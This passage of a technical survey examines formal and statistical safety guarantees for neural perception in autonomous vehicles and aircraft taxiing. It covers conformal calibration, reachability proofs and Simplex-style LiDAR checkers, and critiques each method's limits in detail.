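Engineers can account for pedestrians the detector misses by counting each miss as an infinite error when they calibrate the margin. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians, a margin that covers 90% of all pedestrians must cover 94.7% of the detected ones. If it misses 12%, no finite margin can reach 90%. The guarantee then applies to all pedestrians rather than only the detected ones, but the planner still cannot enlarge the boxes of missed pedestrians because it does not know where they are.

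Under RSS, the car must assume that a road user may be in any place its sensors cannot see, such as behind a building or a parked van, but it may assume that nobody there is moving unreasonably fast. This rule does not cover a pedestrian who is in plain view but whom the detector misses. A stricter planner could treat all space as occupied until it has evidence otherwise, but as described earlier, a detector's scores are a poor guide to whether a region is empty.

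Another option is to use several independent detection systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. If each has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and likewise of reporting a false one, the combined probability of either error is at most

6cp².

The factor c limits how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. If the target is one dangerous error in a billion hours, each subsystem may miss a danger about once in 77,000 hours when c = 1, but only about once in 775,000 hours when c = 100.

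Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that testing each subsystem separately therefore takes on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. They defend the assumption about c with examples, such as radar, which works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Measuring c directly is much harder. If c is 1, two particular subsystems should miss the same danger less than once in 6 billion hours, and no test fleet can confirm such a rate. The vote can also discard useful evidence, since a pedestrian detected only by the LiDAR is outvoted by the other two subsystems.

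### From one frame to an hour

An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so a risk of 0.1% per frame means that the error exceeds the bound 36 times an hour on average. Few of these errors would cause a crash, because most occur when nothing is close to the car's path or exceed the margin only slightly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To match that rate, a self-driving car could have at most one fatal accident for every 36 million of these errors.

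The average also does not show how the errors are spread over time. If each error lasts a single frame, the car travels 1.5 m at 15 m/s before the next measurement, and a tracker can usually bridge the gap. But consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss her in the next. If all 36 errors occur in a row, they last 3.6 s, during which the car travels 54 m, about twice its stopping distance.

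With runs of that length, about 37% of hours contain no errors at all, compared with practically none if the errors are independent. Clustered errors are nevertheless more dangerous, because each run lasts long enough for the car to hit something. A planner that treats errors in successive frames as independent and multiplies their probabilities would greatly underestimate this risk. It would calculate the chance of errors in two successive frames as one in a million, while the true figure could be close to one in a thousand.

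Engineers can treat each encounter with an obstacle as one case, as with whole recordings earlier, and calibrate on the largest overestimate while the obstacle is within braking range. The guarantee then applies per encounter, and multiplying its error probability by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate. If a car meets 100 relevant obstacles an hour and its error may exceed the margin once in 10,000 hours, the allowed probability per encounter is one in a million. A conformal margin at that level requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters.

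### Planners without an object list

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path, so it may not produce a distance or a box that a planner could add a margin to. Engineers could still bound the path itself. Median smoothing, for example, could limit how far each point on the path moves when an attacker changes the image slightly. The path could still lead into an obstacle, however, because such a limit only shows that the path is stable.

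If the network also outputs boxes or a map of occupied space, engineers can calibrate those outputs, enlarge the obstacles by the resulting error margin, and check the path against them. This catches a path that runs through a reported obstacle. It doesn't help if the network misses the obstacle in both the path and the boxes or map, which is plausible because they all depend on the same internal features.

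A barrier function can filter the commands of an end-to-end network. The controller of Dean and colleagues takes a desired command, which could come from the network and may be unsafe, and finds the closest command that satisfies the safety rule. If the network chose to hold 15 m/s with the obstacle reported at 30 m and a 3 m error bound, the filter would brake at 4 m/s² instead. The filter still needs a separate distance estimate with a valid bound, so part of the classical chain remains.

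Conformal prediction can also produce a set of paths instead of a set of classes. In *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025), the planner is a language model that proposes several paths from a written description of the scene. A second language model gives each path a probability, as if the paths were answers to a multiple-choice question. Paths whose probability exceeds a calibrated threshold form the set. If the paths in the set are all similar, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If they differ widely, it hands control to a human.

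Doula and colleagues report up to 70% fewer collisions than with existing planners. They also claim that if the set contains a safe path with 90% probability, the path the car takes is safe with the same probability. This does not follow unless similar paths are equally safe. One path might pass a pedestrian by half a metre while a similar one hits her, and the car may choose the second if her predicted position is wrong. The guarantee also starts from the written description, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom perception left out. Handing over control also takes time. If the human needs 3 s to respond, a car doing 15 m/s travels 45 m before anyone brakes.

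## Verification and tests of perception and control together

A guarantee about single images can fail once a network steers the car, because each steering error changes the next image. Suppose engineers calibrate a lane-keeping network on recordings of a driver who stays within 20 cm of the lane's centre. On the road, the network steers 1 degree too far to the left. After one second at 15 m/s, a car with a 3 m wheelbase is about 65 cm off its line and points 5 degrees away from the lane. Its camera then produces images that hardly occur in the calibration data, so the measured error rate does not apply to them. If the network makes larger errors on such images, the car drifts further.

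Recording the network's own driving doesn't fully solve the problem. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perceive With Confidence* that a planner drives differently once engineers add an error margin to its perception. For example, it might pass a parked van at a greater distance and so see the van from angles that the recordings don't contain. They call this closed-loop distribution shift.

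### Keeping an aircraft on a runway

Much of the early work on verifying camera-based control concerned TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, varying the starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

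When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so perception errors had caused all the failures. The network did badly in the early morning, on clear afternoons when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and where another runway crossed the first and hid its markings. Switching off shadows in the simulator removed the afternoon problem. After retraining on more varied images, the best version succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the crossing.

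Simulation can find failures but can't rule them out. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore tried to prove that a network for the same task was safe. The network takes a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels. A second network generates these images, as in the distance benchmark from the verification competition. This second network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. When the two networks are joined, they compute a steering command from these four numbers, and a verifier can bound that command.

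Reachability analysis extends such a bound over time by computing, for each step, a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in. Suppose a car is at most 0.5 m from the lane's centre, perception misjudges this offset by at most 0.3 m, and at every step the controller removes a fifth of the offset it perceives. In the worst case, the car is at 0.5 m but appears to be at 0.2 m, so it moves back only 0.04 m, to 0.46 m. The limit then falls to 0.43, 0.40 and 0.38 m over the next three steps and approaches 0.30 m. The car therefore stays in its lane if it can be up to 0.6 m off centre without crossing the lane's edge.

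Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells it could reach from each one. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that it stays on the runway from most starting states. The runway's edges are 10 m from the centreline, so staying on the runway is a much weaker requirement than Boeing's 1.5 m.

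The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work, although these caused many of the failures in the earlier tests. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator drew flawed images near the limits. To find what the generator leaves out, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training images.

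Loose bounds were another problem. In the car example, the perceived offset can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8 m, so the correction is at most 0.16 m in either direction. A verifier that ignores the link between offset and correction, as interval bound propagation would, gets ±0.66 m, so the computed set of offsets grows while the real one shrinks. Dividing the range into cells reduces this error but introduces rounding error. With cells 0.1 m wide, even the exact limit of 0.46 m rounds up to 0.5 m, so the computed set doesn't shrink. If the verifier computes four steps before rounding, the limit is 0.38 m, which rounds up to 0.4 m.

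Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, address both errors. They add the vehicle's equations of motion to the joined network, which preserves the link between position and steering, and they chain several steps together before rounding. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system whose images have 24 times as many values. The older method could not prove any starting state safe for this system. They note that proofs about generated images don't guarantee safety in the real world.

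### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replace the image generator with pairs of images from the CARLA driving simulator. They trained four networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command, two for a highway and two for an arterial road (a main urban road, here with tighter bends). For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The smallest network, for the highway in clear conditions only, has 5,152 ReLUs, and the largest, for the arterial road in all four conditions, has 101,888.

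For each of many camera positions along the route, the simulator renders one clear image and one in, say, fog. The perturbation set is every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear image + s × (fog image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1.

A single number s replaces the 7,056 values in the highway networks' 84 by 28 pixel colour images. The verifier CROWN splits the range of s into 16 parts and bounds how much the steering can differ from its value on the clear image.

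To judge whether a steering change is dangerous, Ghalan and colleagues convert the width of the lane into a steering limit:

1. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car can move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to either side.
2. A small steering error e turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of ve/L. After t seconds its heading is off by vet/L, so it moves sideways at v²et/L.
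3. If the error lasts T seconds, the car moves sideways by v²T²e/(2L).
4. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m.
5. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The verifier compares this tolerance with the average steering change over the lap, counting left as positive and right as negative. It certifies a network if the average stays within ±0.0120 even when s takes a different value at each position. The arterial road has 133 positions, so testing only ten strengths at each would mean 10^133 combinations. Computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving a single test case.

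Ghalan and colleagues also drove three laps for each of the 16 test cases, with the condition at full strength. The table gives the verifier's result and the car's largest distance from the lane's centre.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
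| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The four clear cases are uninformative because they compare each clear image with itself. Driving and verification agree on 10 of the other 12. The two exceptions are the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night. For these, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of varying strength that push the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so the verifier is not simply too cautious. A simulated lap has the same fog everywhere, so it cannot test such a pattern. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in a way that keeps pushing the steering in the same direction from one position to the next.

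On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering change exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but not at full strength. In fog, the change was 1.01 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.41 and 0.69 times at full strength. In low sun, it was 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60 and 0.37 times at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures were "between the test cases". A verifier that checked only the full-strength images would have passed both cases.

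### Does the average explain the failures?

The laps don't support that conclusion. The car left its lane at full strength, where the average was well within tolerance, and a problem at a strength of 0.41 cannot explain a failure at 1. The published results include no laps at intermediate strengths, so it is also unknown whether the car would fail there.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that the tolerance assumes the car starts from the middle of the lane. Even in clear conditions, the car strayed up to 0.42 m from the centre with this network, which leaves only 0.25 m for the effect of fog. The images also come from fixed positions along the route, so they may not show what the camera sees once fog has caused the car to drift off its line.

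Averaging over a lap can also hide a local failure. If fog pushes the steering left in one half of the lap and right in the other, the average could be zero even though the car leaves the lane twice. A very large error at one position can stay within the tolerance too. If the network turns the wheel from straight ahead to its full 70 degrees at one of the 133 positions and makes no error at the others, the average is 1/133 = 0.0075, which is 63% of the tolerance.

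Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the single worst image instead, but this rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over stretches of about 16.5 m, the distance the car travels in the formula's 1.85 s, might be a better compromise. The verifier would need more images, since it currently checks only about one every 14 m.

Ghalan and colleagues chose the value of 1.85 s from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the verifier's perfect record there is not independent evidence of its accuracy. They report that every highway result would stay the same over a wide range of values, including the 1.5 s that drivers typically take to react to a surprise. The arterial results are more sensitive. The fog result of 1.01 would fall to the tolerance with 1.84 s and to 0.66 with 1.5 s.

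The arterial road is therefore the real test, and the verifier's results match the laps in four of its six informative cases. Two of those four are the fog and low-sun failures that the average at full strength doesn't explain. In the third, the mixed-trained network in low sun, the certified car used all of its 0.67 m. Only the fourth, the clear-trained network at night, is a convincing success for the verifier, because the bound was 13 times the tolerance and the car left its lane on every lap.

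### Image blends and real weather

Blends are still more realistic than the pixel balls used in most robustness research. A ball large enough to include a night image would also include daytime images with the lane markings erased or redrawn elsewhere, and no network could steer correctly on all of them. Every blend keeps the road and its markings in the same place, and the two end points are images the simulator produces.

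The images in between are less realistic. In the standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 10% of an object's contrast at 50 m and 1% at 100 m. Fog half as dense would leave 32% and 10% at those distances, but a half-strength blend leaves 55% and about 50%. Distant objects therefore stay visible in the blend when real fog would hide them. The result at a strength of 0.41 may therefore depend on an image that real fog would never produce.

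A blend of a day image and a night image resembles a double exposure, with daylight and headlights in the same picture. Blends also misrepresent moving shadows. If a shadow is on the left in one image and on the right in the other, the blend shows two faint shadows instead of one dark shadow in the middle. A moving shadow caused TaxiNet's afternoon failures, so a proof that covers only blends could miss them.

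Ghalan and colleagues also tried a mathematical fog model. It matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. Photographs of the same street in good and bad weather were unsuitable because the camera's position and the traffic also differed. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it at random, so two images can't define its range. Both end points of their blends are also simulated, and the study includes no real driving.

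### Calibrating on whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues deal with the shift caused by the planner by treating an entire environment as one calibration case. Their method, Perceive with Confidence, guides a four-legged robot around chairs in an 8 by 8 m room. The calibration works as follows:

1. Simulate 400 rooms, each with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room, run the detector from 2,000 positions and find the smallest margin that makes its boxes cover every visible chair from all of them.
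3. Rank the 400 margins and choose one large enough to cover at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence.

The resulting margin is 0.75 m on each side of a box. Each room's score accounts for the worst position, so the planner can visit the positions in any order and the guarantee still holds. An otherwise similar method that averages errors over positions gives a margin of only 0.05 m, but its guarantee depends on where the robot goes.

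A margin of 0.75 m on each side makes a chair half a metre wide appear 2 m wide, which could block most of a room. The robot therefore treats a place as occupied only if every observation so far has marked it as occupied. As the robot moves, the enlarged boxes from different angles overlap less, so the free space grows. This is safe only if the boxes cover the whole chair every time. A single miss would permanently remove part of the chair from the map, so a separate guarantee for each image would not be enough.

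In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Dixit and colleagues then made the planner give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal, which changed its routes. With the averaged margin, the share of runs in which the map showed part of a chair as free space rose from 54% to 64%. With the 0.75 m margin, it rose from 0% to 2%, still far below the permitted 15%. They say that the change of route also leads to more collisions with the averaged margin, but in their table collisions fell from 14% to 2%, which is possible because a map error is dangerous only if the robot drives through the wrongly mapped area.

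A real robot also drove through 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, using a 0.73 m margin set in simulation. It avoided collisions in 90% of runs, while the averaged margin led to collisions in half of them. The result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the 85% guarantee, because a robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do at least this well about one time in eight. The real rooms also had more chairs than most of the simulated ones, so the two sets were not strictly exchangeable.

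This approach would be much harder to use on a road. The robot moved at no more than 0.8 m/s among stationary objects, and Dixit and colleagues list moving obstacles as future work. The guarantee also covers only the 2,000 sampled positions, and a detector could fail between them. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 labelled scenes for calibration, each viewed from every position the car might occupy.

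### Different error bounds in different places

A single error margin has to be wide enough for the states where perception is worst, so it is wider than necessary elsewhere. Perception error often depends on the vehicle's state. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed, and a wall reflects laser light away from the sensor at certain angles. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces the excess margin by calibrating a separate error bound for each region of states. Like a perception contract, the bound varies with the state, but it comes from measured errors instead of the controller's needs.

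The method divides the states into rectangular regions. For every recorded run, it takes the largest perception error within each region. Conformal prediction then turns each region's values into an error bound for that region. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure rate among the regions. If a 5% failure rate is split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 recorded runs.

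A genetic algorithm searches for good places to put the boundaries. It starts with random boundaries, keeps the better half, then combines and alters them to produce new candidates. A candidate scores well if its bounds are small where the vehicle spends the most time and early in the run, since early errors have longer to grow. Reachability analysis then uses the bound for whichever region the vehicle could be in.

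Geng and colleagues compared this with bounds that vary by time step. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its position was estimated from blurred images. The second was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to take a corner. The table shows the settings with the smallest reachable sets. Set size is the sum of the position ranges over 90 steps for Mountain Car and the total area over 50 steps for the racing car. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs in which perception errors stayed within their bounds.

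| Test | Bounds vary by | Reachable set | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | State, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the reachable set shrank by 21%, but the computation took five times as long. With only two regions, the set was much larger than with time-based bounds, so the division must be fairly fine to help. For the racing car, the set shrank by only 0.5%, but the proven distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm, which is the more useful gain. The state-based bounds had higher coverage than the 95% needed, which suggests they could be tighter still.

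Branching takes up much of the computing time. If the car would steer left in some states in the reachable set and right in others, the verifier must follow both possibilities, and each may split again at the next step. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. For the racing car, allowing 25 branches instead of 300 cut the time needed to verify 5 seconds of driving to 49 hours, but the proven distance from the wall fell to 9 cm.

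Geng and colleagues avoid closed-loop shift differently from Dixit and colleagues. They record the runs with the same controller they verify and use the error bounds only in the analysis, so the vehicle drives exactly as it did during calibration. If engineers change the controller because the proof fails, they need to record new runs. They also need new runs for a different track, because the racing car's regions are places on one corner. The camera-based groups of Marques and Berenson avoid the need for new runs on a different track, but their method does not bound perception errors and assumes that the vehicle's position and speed are known.

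## Simple checkers that do not rely on the neural network

The guarantees so far are all meant to limit a neural network's errors, and engineers must repeat much of the work when they retrain the network. They can instead leave the network unverified and add a small program, called a checker, that can overrule it. The main system proposes an action, such as holding speed, and the checker either allows the action or brakes.

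Engineers call this design Simplex. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex flight controller runs alongside a second one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. But in a car, most of the complexity is in perception. If the backup controller gets its obstacle list from the same neural network as the main controller, it too will fail to avoid a pedestrian the network misses.

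The checker could do its own perception, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that it could be simple enough to verify while also catching real dangers and avoiding needless braking. In falling snow, many laser beams reflect off nearby flakes. A checker that brakes when 10% of the beams return early would miss a motorcycle that blocks 5% of them. Lowering the threshold to 1% would catch the motorcycle, but snow could then stop the car on an empty road. Separating snowflakes from obstacles takes more complex software, which is harder to verify.

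### Evidence that the lane is clear

Certified Control leaves the snow filtering to the main system, which must then give the checker evidence that its proposed action is safe. To continue ahead, the main system submits selected LiDAR points, which the scanner has digitally signed so that the main system cannot alter them. Jackson and colleagues call these signed points a certificate, but it describes one moment on the road and has no perturbation set.

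Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests three conditions:

1. Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the space the car will pass through.
3. Neighbouring points are no further apart than a set limit.

Suppose the stopping distance is 26.25 m and the limit is 20 cm in each direction. A pedestrian standing in the middle of the lane would block several beams. If the main system mistakes her for snow and leaves out her points, the remaining points have a hole, and the checker rejects the package.

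The checker is 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 for the main system's filtering code and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker carries out the specified checks. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to confirm that, for rows of 3 to 99 points, any line segment longer than the allowed spacing contains at least one point.

The step from a line to a surface seems to contain a mistake. The points in a row may lie above or below the row's nominal height. With rows 20 cm apart and a tolerance of 5 cm, the published limit is 25 cm, so the checker should detect anything taller. But if one row is 5 cm too low and the next is 5 cm too high, the gap between them is 30 cm, and a 28 cm box fits inside it. Counting the tolerance twice would fix this.

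Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted the evidence when the way ahead was clear apart from the confetti. When they changed the filter so that it wrongly removed plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the checker rejected the evidence. They do not report how often the checker stopped the car needlessly.

The safety argument still relies on the scanner, the brakes and the low-level control software, as well as the lane edges, stopping distance and spacing limits in the package. If a faulty main system could set the spacing limit to 10 m, the check would be worthless. The LiDAR tests did not include the digital signatures, although signing and checking 100 points took only 1.4 milliseconds in a separate trial.

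The beams spread out from the scanner, so the space they clear is a pyramid with its base at the stopping distance. If the base is 3.5 m wide at 26.25 m, the pyramid is only 1.3 m wide at 10 m. The pyramid would have covered a stationary obstacle when the car was further away, but it can miss a pedestrian who has just stepped into the side of the lane. Engineers would need to check a wider area to include her.

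A beam that never returns also provides no evidence. If a scanner is 2.2 m above a flat road, a beam that is 1.5 m above the road at the stopping distance reaches the ground about 83 m away. If the scanner's range is 75 m, that beam does not return, and the main system may be unable to prove that an empty road is clear.

### Obstacles that a LiDAR algorithm cannot miss

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, give the checker its own perception algorithm, Depth Clustering, which uses no neural network and is simple enough to analyse. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest laser beam, works upwards and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

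Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface. The slope changes in two steps, from 0 degrees on the road to 90 degrees between the two points on the surface, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, which the algorithm cannot miss. If only one beam hits the obstacle, for example 15 cm above the road, the algorithm detects the obstacle only if the last point on the road is less than 85 cm away.

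The smallest obstacle the algorithm is sure to detect therefore depends on the beam spacing, which grows with distance. If the beams are 20 cm apart where they reach the obstacle, the lowest one hits within 20 cm of the road and the next within 40 cm. Two beams are then certain to hit any upright obstacle at least 40 cm tall.

Bansal and colleagues applied the analysis to the roof scanner in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings. It has 64 beams and sits 2.18 m above the road. The minimum detectable height stayed below 0.5 m at every distance up to 75 m, including for surfaces that slope at 60 degrees and for obstacles 27 cm off the ground. The result depends on several conditions:

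- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a measurable signal.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 7 cm at 30 m and 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything closer than 6.7 m.
- The obstacle's surface must rise at more than 10 degrees, or the algorithm will treat it as road.

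*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the method to air taxis, describes the original limits as applying to obstacles with flat surfaces, such as boxes. Pedestrians and bicycles fit that description less well. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then groups points into objects and removes noise, and those steps could delete a real obstacle.

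Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings. They counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of the side facing the car and overestimated the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% of the distance. At 30 m, the limit is 1.6 m, which is within the 3.75 m that the earlier perception contract allows at 15 m/s.

| Labelled obstacles | Number |
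|---|---|
| All obstacles in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the algorithm | 93,030 |
| Also at risk of a collision | 7,565 |
| Passed the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Failed because the label was too large or misplaced | 153 |
| Failed because the algorithm split a vehicle in two | 10 |
| Missed | 0 |

Zero misses is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than 7,565 successes suggest. Bansal and colleagues inspected the 163 failures themselves and judged all of them acceptable. The same obstacle can also appear in many frames, and all ten split detections were of a single vehicle. The test did not measure false alarms.

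### From a detection limit to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this algorithm in a checker that can brake the car. The checker compares the obstacles it detects with those reported by Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, and brakes if Apollo has missed one that the car could hit before stopping.

For an obstacle 0.75 m tall and a simulated 32-beam scanner, they calculate a safe speed of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed, the vehicle can stop within about 21 m, the range in which detection is guaranteed, although the scanner can measure up to 100 m. The calculation assumes braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, but in their timing tests, detection and comparison together took up to 48 milliseconds. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier stopping example, the safe speed falls to 13.2 m/s.

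In simulation, they removed obstacles from Apollo's list and compared a car using the checker with one that braked from the start. The outcomes were the same at initial speeds below 17.7 m/s, but the car with the checker had more collisions at higher speeds. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car, but not vehicles that cross the road or approach head-on.

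### False braking

If a checker runs ten times a second, one false alarm in 36,000 checks causes a possibly dangerous emergency stop every hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent stops caused by isolated errors, but it would delay braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 s, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier design can slow a car substantially even when the neural networks work correctly. In the new version, the checker sends the main system a list of the safety limits its proposed action would break and requests another. It overrides the main system only if the new proposal also fails. The proof assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action and always has a safe one available.

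The new checker can also use a neural network's lane detection, for example to avoid braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues accept this if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. However, low sun could make both fail at once. If the main system misses a pedestrian while the checker is using the wrong lane edges, the checker may ignore the pedestrian too.

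### Weather, low objects and shared faults

Fog shortens the range within which any LiDAR-based proof holds. As a rule of thumb, *Perception Simplex* says range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A 75 m range would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, which would limit the car to about 7 m/s under the earlier braking assumptions. In dense fog the range would be 0.75 m, and the car could barely move.

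Rain and spray can also reflect beams early. A simple detector that doesn't filter out these reflections may make the car brake for the spray behind a lorry. Certified Control lets the main system leave these reflections out of its evidence, but if too few beams pass through the spray, the system cannot assemble valid evidence and the car must stop.

When a very dark or transparent surface returns no signal, Depth Clustering has no point to classify as an obstacle, so it may miss the object. Under Certified Control, the missing points leave a gap in the evidence, which is safer but probably leads to more needless stops.

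A plank lying on the road can be too low for either method, and a horizontal barrier can fit between two rows of beams. The checker must also ignore a sign well above the car but brake for the side of a trailer, so an error in the measured height could cause a needless stop or a collision.

Both designs also depend on the scanner working correctly. Dirt on its cover or a wrong mounting angle could affect the checker and the main system together. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the checker its own sensor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) addresses faults in the computer instead. Its design runs the neural networks and the safety monitor in isolated parts of one chip, which protects the monitor if the networks' software runs late or is hacked, but not if the whole chip fails.

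A rule-based checker may still depend on the model it checks. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applies explicit traffic-safety rules to a driving model's commands and reports a 15% rise in task success. But the rules use scene information from the same model, so a pedestrian missing from that information cannot trigger them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes cross-checking perception with auxiliary sensors, which would help catch such omissions.

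### What geometry cannot tell a planner

A network's robustness certificate can be valid even when the network misses a pedestrian. A LiDAR checker can detect the pedestrian directly, and its proof is no harder when the network is larger.

However, LiDAR geometry does not show whether a traffic light is red, so driving through a red light can pass every check if the junction is empty. The checker also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it does not flag a pedestrian waiting at the kerb until she steps into the car's path. The planner still needs the neural network for classes, signals and predictions, and errors in those outputs need separate guarantees.

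Jackson and colleagues built a second checker for lane lines, which tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible as edges or bright areas in the camera image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong lines but failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. A line of sunlight on a concrete barrier might pass all these tests, so a third version uses LiDAR to check that the lines lie on the ground. They have not formally verified either of these checkers.

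### Developers' rule-based layers

Car-technology companies now describe similar designs. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a safety system, Halos, that pairs Alpamayo, an AI driving model, with "independent safety checks". Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes a classical safety system that runs in parallel with an end-to-end driving system. Mobileye's safe-distance rules also constrain a planner, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the rules are hard to verify from end to end because they depend on the car's full perception system.

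These product descriptions contain no proofs. NVIDIA also mentions certified development processes, but those cover how engineers build the software, not which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. A claim like the one in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* would give the smallest detectable obstacle at each distance and the conditions under which that limit holds. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public research on end-to-end driving also offers better test results rather than formal guarantees.

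It is also unclear how independent the NVIDIA checks are. SelfDrivingCars360 describes the Halos guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking, but lists "world model perception" in the same layer. If that perception uses neural networks, the braking rules could fail to brake for a pedestrian because a network missed her.

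## Attacks and stress tests on commercial and research systems

When a perception system has no certificate, researchers can still measure how easily it fails. They alter a sign, an image or a radar signal and record the system's output. These tests can include disturbances too large or too irregular for most current proofs, such as heavy blur or rain at night, but their results apply only to the cases tested.

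### Printed signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The researchers had no access to the car's software. They printed speed limit signs with changes that people would find hard to notice, and these signs fooled the car consistently in real driving.

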